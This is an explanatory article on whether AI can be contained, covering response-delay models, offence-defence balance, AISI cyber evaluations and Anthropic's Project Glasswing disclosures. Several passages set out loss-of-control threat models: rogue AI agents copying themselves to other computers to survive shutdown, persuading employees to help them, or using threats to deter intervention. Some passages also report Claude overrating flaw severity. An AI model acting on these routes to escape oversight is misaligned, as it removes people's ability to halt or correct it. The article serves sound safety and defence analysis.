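# How the speed of defence in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion affects whether an AI can be contained

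## What does it mean to contain an AI, and why do defenders' reactions matter?

In discussions of AI risk, containment means keeping the ability to halt an AI system or reverse its effects, including harm people do with it, before the damage becomes permanent. The systems in question are general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the agents that developers build by giving these models tools and letting them carry out long tasks on their own. For example, a bank can contain the theft of a card by cancelling it and refunding the losses, but nobody can recall an intimate photograph once thousands of strangers have copied it.

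Some writers think of containing an AI as keeping it from getting out. In the "AI box" thought experiment, a very capable system sits inside an isolated computer, and the question is whether it could escape. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this with making the outside world robust enough to stop a hostile system when it tries to do harm. If people could do that, it would also protect against a rogue state, or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power, and it would make models that anyone can download much less dangerous.

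Containability also comes in degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. From these they drew three categories. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the standard case. They acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, and they used economic impact as a stand-in for both scales. Still, the categories help because people use "loss of control" for all three. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, reserve the phrase for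 cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Much of what defenders can hope to influence is which of those two it is.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which evaluators judge a model able to cause a stated kind of severe harm. Airport security applies a simple threshold when it bans knives above a certain blade length, regardless of how strong the cockpit door is.

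AI developers have adopted rules of the same form. Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, several have published safety frameworks under which they respond when a model reaches a given threshold, for example by tightening security or pausing deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

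*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, argues that a test of ability does not measure risk, because capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". The harm that results from a model's capabilities also depends on the attacker's motives, the separate steps of the attack, and the targets' defences, which differ enormously. An assessment that leaves these out can underestimate or overestimate the risk.

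Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, illustrate the problem. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. By May 2026 one frontier model had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But the institute's simulations lacked some of what a real intruder would meet, including active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alert, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute said that its evidence did not show how the models would perform against defended company systems. A firm whose staff watch for alerts at night might stop the same model at the fifth step, while a small clinic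 running old software might not notice even the completed attack.

The test cannot measure the required capability, which is the ability an attacker needs to succeed against the defences in place at a given time. For example, a bicycle thief with hand cutters can easily cut a cable lock but not a hardened steel one. If the owners on a street switch to steel locks, the required capability rises even though the thief's cutters are the same, and the thief now needs better tools or more skill.

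The change of locks is an example of defensive adaptation, meaning any change outside the model that reduces the harm a given AI capability can do. How well it works depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers must spend or achieve, compared with defenders, to succeed. If a cheap power tool opens every lock an ordinary cyclist can afford, the balance favours thieves, and buying locks will not help much. AI can shift this balance either way, since an ability that helps intruders often helps defenders too. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a programme that explores using frontier models to defend public bodies against cyberattacks, prompted by the same jump in ability that had worried the evaluators.

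A threshold set once, by testing a model alone, therefore goes out of date even if the model never changes. A model over the threshold becomes manageable if defenders repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Or a hospital may connect its equipment to the internet, giving a model that evaluators had passed as safe something to attack. Such changes are difficult to include in a formal risk estimate. One proposal that Jackson and colleagues review includes defences in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how the probability of one event depends on others. But the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so without extensions it cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

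### Misuse, and models that act on their own

Containment can fail in two quite different ways. In the first, a person misuses a model, as when a criminal has it write fraudulent emails or a terrorist asks it for help with a pathogen. In the second, the model acts against the wishes of the people who operate it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAND researchers rehearsed an extreme version of the second, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, with participants who played senior US officials.

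The distinction matters because defenders have different tools in each case. A human attacker supplies the motive and can be deterred by the threat of prison. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can also close the attacker's account. The developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its parameters, and it cannot be withdrawn after release. When the AI itself is the adversary, there is no obvious way to deter it with punishment, so containment depends on whether people can deny it what it needs and still switch it off.

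Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have some propensity to do so, and people must have placed it where it has the opportunity. The propensity could come from flawed training or from a person instructing the model to escape oversight. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the model can reach and which actions it has permission to take. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing can start up new machines for itself, which a customer-service chatbot normally can't do. Experts disagree considerably about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some consider the worst outcomes implausible because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch the behaviour in time.

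Cyber, persuasive and biological abilities affect containment differently. With cyber ability, an AI can break into other computers and copy itself there, so it survives when someone shuts down the original. With persuasion, it can get human help, for instance from an employee who rents a server for it or ignores a warning. Biological ability does little to keep an AI running, but it would let a person or an AI cause or threaten mass harm, and a credible threat could make people hesitate to intervene.

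### Avoiding, defending against and remedying a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of what defenders can do outside the model. It divides the path from an AI system to its damage into five stages: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider impacts follow. Measures aimed at the first two stages, which the paper calls capability-modifying interventions, change which capabilities exist or who gets them. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing it only to selected customers. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and works on the last three stages. The paper compares the two approaches to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that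 will happen anyway.

Their running example is spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker tailors a message to a particular victim. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write such messages to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get confidential designs.

The manufacturer and the state can first try to avoid the attack. The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the authorities make prosecution likely enough to deter some criminals. If the messages go out anyway, defence means stopping them from succeeding. The company trains its staff, and their mail software flags suspicious messages. Very few people can open the most sensitive files, and they need a colleague's approval to do so. If the criminal still gets the designs and sells them to a foreign government, a remedy limits what the buyer gains. The company may have planted false documents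 among the real ones, and its own government can make it less attractive for engineers to work for the buyer, who will often need their unwritten know-how to understand the documents.

Nobody in this story touches the language model. The false documents are a remedy, but they work only if someone planted them before the theft.

The case for relying on such measures rests largely on the falling cost of training capable models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. If the trend continues, a government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to supervise very small organisations,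 and perhaps private citizens. *Small models, big threats* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that need little computing power, which rules based on computing power are likely to miss, and lists social resilience among the alternatives. Restrictions also make models less useful, since a model that knows no virology cannot help a medical student learn it.

Bernardi's essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offers road safety as an encouraging precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But cars had been killing people for decades by then, so the precedent is less encouraging about speed. There is also little direct evidence so far that equivalent measures work for AI, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete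 research on their effectiveness. Success in one field need not carry over to another, because resilience is always resilience to a particular threat, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) notes. A country that handles phishing well may be helpless against a new virus.

### The argument for restricting capabilities first

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on the models themselves. Others would put those controls first because some harms arrive faster than any defence, and this is a serious argument. A remedy works only if someone is left to apply it and the damage can be repaired. Extinction cannot be remedied, so avoidance and defence would have to work every time. Releasing a model's parameters is also irreversible, so a society that overestimates its defences cannot take the model back. In biology, Bengio and colleagues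 cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it, though a single study is weak support for so large a claim.

People who reason this way often point to weapons of mass destruction. Besides relying on shelters and antidotes, governments restrict access to fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. The equivalent for AI would be to track advanced chips, guard the parameters of the most capable models, and have companies block dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, takes a milder version of this position. It accepts that even the strongest safeguards will let some threats through and recommends preparing for them, provided this reinforces AI governance rather than replacing it.

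In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead advise the United States to build up resilience and the means to counter AI-enabled military threats, whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy does not involve restricting the pace of progress.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage could become permanent if a harmful process runs unchecked even for a short time, and they recommend staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually, because it gives everyone else longer to adapt. Such a restriction gives defenders a head start, the time between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability. Whether the head start is long enough depends on the response delay, the time from learning of a new threat to having a working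 defence where it is needed. A few months might be ample for a company that has to retrain its staff and change who can open which files. They would help much less against a threat for which nobody has yet found a defence, and the argument for holding the capability back is strongest in that case.

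## When does crossing a capability threshold start a race, and when is it decisive?

Whether defenders have enough time also depends on how soon an attack does irreversible damage. A simple model with four quantities makes the comparison more exact.

Let A(t) be attackers' ability at time t, and D(t) the ability an attack needs to succeed, measured on the same scale. Attacks fail while A is below D. A can cross above D when attackers get a better model or defenders let their protection lapse. Let L be the time defenders take to bring D back above A after a successful attack, and H the time from that attack to irreversible harm. If L is shorter than H, the crossing starts a race, in which defenders take some damage, recover and prepare for the next crossing. If not, the crossing is decisive.

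Suppose a hospital keeps vaccines in a freezer that its staff control over the internet, and an intruder uses an AI agent to switch the freezer off. The vaccines spoil after eight hours, so H is eight hours. If the technicians need three hours to notice, shut the intruder out and restart the freezer, they save the vaccines. If they need twenty, the vaccines spoil. A warning one day before the attack would have prevented the loss even then, because the technicians could have started their twenty hours of work early. In general, defenders who learn of a threat some time W before the first successful attack need L to be shorter than W + H.

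H also depends on whose loss we consider. The hospital has lost its vaccines for good, but the health service can send another delivery, so for the country this is still a race. To be decisive for a whole society, a crossing would have to do harm that no outside help could repair.

Some harms leave almost no time to respond. Once a thief has copied a company's designs, for example, it is too late to lock the network. When H is close to zero, speeding up the response achieves nothing, so D has to be high enough in advance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph that models attackers and defenders who both keep improving their AI, similarly concludes that in the financial system, only prevention built in beforehand reduces harm that is system-wide and irreversible.

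### What makes up the response delay

Defenders have to detect a threat, design a defence, test it, deploy it wherever people need it and then maintain it. If each stage starts when the previous one ends, L is the sum of the first four, and the longest of them largely determines the total. Suppose a firm needs 2 days to discover a flaw in its software, 1 day to write a patch, 4 days to test it and 90 days to install it on all its machines, for a total of 97 days. An AI that writes patches instantly would save the firm one day, while halving the installation time would save 45. Even if the firm overlapped the stages, it would need at least 90 days.

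So a large improvement in one stage can leave L almost unchanged, and people who want to shorten L should start with the slowest stage. In June 2026 the US cyber defence agency CISA, citing AI threats, gave government officials three days to deal with serious vulnerabilities in their networks (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*). The rule pushes officials to deploy patches faster, but it doesn't help with flaws that nobody has detected or that have no patch.

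A working defence still needs maintenance, which is easy to forget. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an AI system under attack, such as an assistant that reads documents in which someone may have hidden malicious instructions. In each round of testing, defenders look for attacks that work and repair what they find. They will eventually block every attack if there are finitely many possible attacks, each unrepaired attack has at least some fixed chance ε of being found in each round, every repair works, and maintenance ensures that no later update undoes an earlier repair. With N possible attacks, the chance that any is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. For 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 225 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none is left.

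The condition about later updates is hard to meet in practice, because further training can weaken safety behaviour a language model has already learned. The assumption that the number of attacks is finite is also doubtful. If developers keep letting the system read longer inputs, new attacks become possible, and although defenders eventually block each one, there may always be another they haven't blocked yet.

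Majumdar and Chavan also have the defender choose how much to spend on finding holes and how much on repairing them before the attacker decides how hard to search. In their numerical experiments, faster repair shortened break-ins without making them less likely. Shorter break-ins limit harm that builds up over time, as when an intruder slowly copies a database, and can also make an attack less profitable. To prevent harm that happens at once, the defender has to find the hole before the attacker does.

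### How much attackers gain while defenders respond

A defence has to beat the ability attackers have when the defence arrives, which may be much greater than when work on it began. If the attackers' ability, A, doubles every T months and defenders take L months to respond, A grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in that time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides one estimate of T. It measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its estimate three months earlier was 8 months. The research firm Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six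 months, safety researchers find*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. The table therefore includes a hypothetical doubling time of three months.

| Doubling time T | Growth of A in 2 weeks | In 100 days | In 326 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.04 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
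| 5.7 months | 1.06 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 4.7 months | 1.07 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 1.11 | 2.1 | 11.9 |

Two weeks would be quick for a software fix. Vaccine planners aim to produce a vaccine for a new pathogen within 100 days, and the first Covid-19 vaccine took about 326 days. The doubling times all come from cyber tasks, and AI ability in biology may grow faster or more slowly, so the last two columns are not a forecast for that field.

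During a two-week response, attackers become only 4% to 11% more capable, so it hardly matters which doubling time is right. Over a response that takes most of a year, they could become anywhere from two and a half to twelve times as capable, depending on the doubling time. Defenders with a long L therefore have to prepare for attackers whose capability they can't predict.

Task length is only a stand-in for harmful ability. A model that completes tasks 4.9 times as long does not do 4.9 times as much damage, and a small gain might supply the one step an attacker was missing. AISI calls task length an inexact predictor because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily do others that people find hard. The estimate also depends on the test's design. AISI counted a model as able to do a task if the model succeeded 80% of the time, and it capped the amount of text the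 model could process, Help Net Security reported. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a limit. AISI's longest task was only 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

The growth factor also matters much more for defences that work by degree, such as a filter that catches most fraudulent messages but lets the best ones through, than for a patch that removes a flaw completely. Such a patch stops attackers from using the flaw whether they are 1.07 or 4.9 times as capable as before.

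### What happens when both sides have better tools

So far attackers have improved steadily while defenders have worked on a single response. Both sides often have access to the same AI tools. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides increase their efforts together.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main cyber example concerns zero-days, which are flaws known to attackers but not to the software's developers or users. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If both find 10, the defenders will on average have found one of the attackers' ten, leaving the attackers with 9 zero-days. If both find 50, the attackers are left with 25. But if both find 90, the attackers are left with only 9 again, and if both find all 100, with none. More effort on both sides therefore helps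 attackers at first and defenders later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line where the enemy can concentrate, but a large enough one can cover the whole front.

Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If ten missiles fly towards a ship, its crew fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, then on average 0.9 missiles get through. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, an average of 9 get through. The crew can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors at once, because the interceptors would start to get in each other's way. Defenders benefit from growth on both sides only if they can eventually cover every route that an attacker might take.

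In software, the answer depends on assumptions that Garfinkel and Dafoe state. They assume that no new flaws appear during the contest, but real developers add code all the time, which can introduce new flaws. They expect defence to win clearly only if its tools can find most flaws faster than new ones arrive. They also assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar AI models, they may well find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

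The most important assumption here is that everything happens in a single round. The model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, as if L were zero, but an attacker can still use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Even if defenders win in the end, they first have to get through the middle of the contest, when both sides have found fifty flaws and the attackers hold the most zero-days. If a decisive attack succeeds during that time, the defenders' later advantage is useless.

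Attackers can also gain by making defenders' tools less effective, which the zero-day example leaves out. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI adds to an attack with how much it adds to a defence. Before either side uses AI, the comparison depends only on how well each side's tools work. Once both do, it also depends on how much offensive AI damages defensive AI, and this effect grows as defenders rely more on AI. A balance that looks good for defenders at the start of a race may therefore get worse during it.

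### Layered defences and the speed of detection

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the common claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. The reasons apply when a defender has several layers of protection, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions.

In the simplest version of Lohn's model, an attack has to get past all n layers, and each layer fails with probability p. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of N attacks gets through is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. With ten fairly weak layers, each of which fails 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a breach. To keep the chance that low against a million attacks, the defender needs 25 layers. Adding 15 layers to withstand 200,000 times as many attacks looks worthwhile, although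 Lohn acknowledges that every layer can cost money and slow down legitimate users.

In another version, each layer only delays the attacker, who takes an average time τ to get past it, while the defender detects intruders at a rate λ. The chance of getting past n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), so for a given number of layers it depends only on λτ, the speed of detection relative to the speed of attack. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, λτ stays the same, although faster attackers can also make more attempts. But a change on one side has a large effect. With ten layers and λτ equal to 1, an intruder succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. If attacks become twice as fast and detection doesn't, an intruder succeeds about once in 148.

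Lohn notes that defenders can sometimes slow things down on purpose, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts. AI also can't easily speed up some steps, such as waiting for an employee to open a fraudulent email.

The most worrying case is an attacker who learns, so that a layer stays broken once breached. Lohn considers 100,000 such attackers facing 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance of at least one attacker breaching all the layers is then just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to roughly 1 in 100 million, while halving it makes a breach almost certain. These results are encouraging for an organisation that detects intruders well and can be sure it will continue to, but less reassuring for one that has only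 guessed its detection rate.

The model makes other simplifications that help the defender. It treats layers as independent, although one stolen administrator password may open several of them. After detecting an intruder, the defender is supposed to repair every broken layer, which again leaves out the time this takes. (In the attackers' favour, it ignores the fact that a repair prompted by one intruder also keeps out others.)

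AISI ran a test in 2026 that comes close to Lohn's learning attacker. Its Zero Energy range simulates the hardened network of a company doing sensitive research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments, built their own tools and combined what they learned from different parts of the network.

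But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the machines had automated protection but no people responding to attacks. A model could therefore fail repeatedly with little risk that someone would remove it. A misconfigured router also let the models bypass some of the outer machines, a kind of shortcut that Lohn's independent layers rule out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

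The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. At AISI's February rate, five months is long enough for the length of tasks that models can complete to double.

Organisations also start with very different numbers of layers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. This shortage of skilled attackers has probably helped protect weakly defended organisations, and AI could end it. The same increase in A might then start a race at a large bank but be decisive against a small supplier.

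### Does it help that the best models belong to a few developers?

If defenders get each new capability before attackers do, they can raise D before A reaches it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this might keep happening even as training costs fall. Cheaper training lets more people reach any given level of performance (the access effect), but it also lets the biggest spenders train better models than before (the performance effect). The leading developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and they can use their better models to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models.

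This lead shrinks if there is a performance ceiling, a level beyond which improvement is impossible or no longer useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a huge budget can't do much better today than a student with a laptop. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders at a ceiling could still run more copies of their models but would no longer have better models.

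How much a lead in capability helps defenders seems to depend on the domain. In a program with a fixed number of flaws, performance reaches a ceiling once a model can find them all. If the leading developers find them first and users install the repairs, others can do little harm when they catch up, because no flaws are left to find. In biology, an attacker's model only has to be good enough to help make one dangerous agent. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In that case, a lead helps defenders little even if performance has no ceiling.

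The basic version of the model also assumes that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. Open-weight releases and theft both break this assumption, as stated in the paper. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI has found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models could. That lead is real, but it would run out in less than 326 days.

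This also assumes that the leaders can trust their own models. Pilz and colleagues point out that a model that is hard to control may be hard to use for defence. Developers who slow down to make their models safe could also lose some of their lead.

### The claim that biology and critical infrastructure favour attackers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have a significant advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. They conclude that governments should restrict access to AI systems that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

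In biology, their argument is mostly about L. Developing a cure for an engineered pathogen takes longer than creating and releasing one, and many viruses still have no cure. Meanwhile, the pathogen reproduces, so the damage grows. For infrastructure, they blame what they call patch lag. Some systems go without patches for years or decades because they can't stop running, their developer has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old software. An attacker may also burn out a power transformer, which can take years to replace. They make an exception for software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

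They add that an attacker needs only one overlooked vulnerability, while defenders must deal with all of them. When an operator has several layers of defence, this is the weakest part of the argument, since one flaw may get an intruder through only one layer. It is stronger for an old controller connected directly to the internet, and Lohn also notes that exposed services may have few layers. Patch lag concerns only one kind of defence. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, advised organisations not to put systems online unless necessary, Satter reported. Disconnecting a pump raises the capability an attacker needs without any patch, but it does not guarantee safety, since the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection.

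Lohn's companion paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. The term can refer to spending, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an attack, and these measures can favour different sides. Whichever side it favours, the aim is still to push the balance towards defence. That is sensible advice for someone protecting a network, but a government deciding whether to let a technology spread can't ignore the question as easily. Hendrycks and colleagues have the government's decision in mind.

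Crossing a threshold can also give attackers an advantage without being decisive. Covid-19, though not an attack, spread for most of a year before the first vaccine was ready. Millions of people died, but societies kept functioning until the defence arrived, so for society as a whole L was shorter than H. An engineered pathogen could be much worse. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that could evade the immune system. Still, the argument that biology favours attackers is fairly convincing about how many people could die before a cure arrives, but less convincing as a reason to think society could not recover.

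It is also unclear whether greater effort on both sides would eventually help defenders in biology, as it does in the model of software flaws. It would do so only if they covered every route an attacker could take, and nobody knows how many dangerous pathogens are possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

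## How fast can defenders find and repair software flaws with AI?

Defenders can hope to respond fastest in software, because a developer can change a program in an afternoon and its users can download the new version the same day. In 2026 AI made finding flaws much faster, but it has so far helped less with checking and repairing them.

### The steps from a suspected flaw to a released patch

Suppose an AI model scans the source code of a free photo viewer and flags a possible flaw that would let a stranger take control of the computer through a damaged image file. Someone first has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it, and also check whether it is already known and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use. They then rate its severity, usually from low to critical, so that people can repair the worst flaws first. Next they report it privately to the maintainers, the people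 responsible for the program's code. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw secret for 90 days to give the maintainers time to fix it. The maintainers write a patch, test that it removes the flaw and breaks nothing else, and release it.

AI has sped up discovery the most. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source programs, logged more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in nine years, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Anthropic's Claude models found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source programs in about one year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these by November and confirmed 6,009 as real, according to Anthropic (2026).

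Engineers can verify a reported flaw faster when the report includes a working demonstration of the attack, because they can run it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software protects much of the web's traffic, called the AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling". He found Anthropic's recent reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

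Models can also rate the severity of flaws instantly, but their ratings tend to be too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers assessing the same flaws gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would therefore treat almost every flaw as urgent.

AI can also draft patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to including a candidate patch whenever its tools produce one. But maintainers still have to decide whether to accept the patch, and they will have to look after the code for years afterwards.

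### What Project Glasswing found, and how much of it maintainers repaired

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of how these steps work together. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Within a month they had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers.

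Anthropic publishes the open-source results on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for 22 May in a public mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. He noted that on the dashboard, "disclosed" means reported to the maintainers, not made public. The table compares those figures with the ones Anthropic published on 2 November, 164 days later.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per day |
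|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% | |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. If Anthropic had stopped sending reports on 2 November, maintainers working at the same rate would have needed almost four years to clear the backlog.

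Still, the gap between the rates of reporting and repair has narrowed. According to Help Net Security, the security company Tuskira calculated that Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day over roughly the first nine weeks, while maintainers repaired 1.5 a day. That is more than 16 reports for every repair. Since May, there have been between six and seven.

Several things make these figures hard to interpret. One is that most of the reports reached maintainers without an independent check. Outside firms had vetted 1,862 of the 5,087, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything it had. Some of these will be false alarms that need no patch. (Tuskira described all 1,596 reports in the May total as verified, but Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them unvetted.)

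Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports also excludes many that duplicated the company's own other findings, which it stopped counting in November. In October, the company had said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers therefore probably had to read considerably more than 21 reports a day, even though fewer distinct flaws needed repair.

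Anthropic probably undercounts the patches, because some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to search for the change. The count also doesn't measure whether users have installed the patches.

Finally, the many recent reports whose 90 days had not run out explain only part of the backlog. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports in the May total were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to them, 967 would still have had no known patch. Duplicates and unannounced repairs would lower that number, though probably not close to zero. Attackers' models also improve in that time, so by November many more attackers may be able to find a flaw that only the best models could find in May.

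Maintainers seem to repair the dangerous flaws first. In May, 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%) had a patch, compared with about 2% of the rest. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

### Are the critics of these figures right?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May figures. He found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He was right about the patches, although most of the reports were only weeks old. Withholding the details is easier to defend, because publishing them before a flaw is repaired would help attackers.

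Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that lets outsiders partly check its findings. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. This makes it very hard to change a finding after its hash is published, but it isn't evidence that the finding was important. The ledger lists only 7,349 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, so outsiders can't check the rest.

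Patrick Garrity, who wrote the comparison of severity ratings, works for the security company VulnCheck and has followed the project since April. His November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger lists as fixed, only 15 more than in September. He calls this a "staggering failure".

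That comparison is too harsh. Most of the 37,966 never reached a maintainer, so nobody had the chance to patch them. The 217 also seems to be an undercount. Anthropic's dashboard had 629 patches on the same day, 208 more than Garrity found there in September. Garrity has also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic's guide to the dashboard doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the ledger may be slow to show repairs because it omits a flaw's details until the disclosure period ends. Even with the higher count, seven out of eight reported flaws have no known patch, so Garrity's main point about the gap between discovery and repair holds.

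He also questions how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real while marking so many as duplicates. The two are consistent because Anthropic counts a finding as a "true positive" if the bug exists, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers don't think it worth fixing. The percentage therefore overstates how much useful information maintainers receive.

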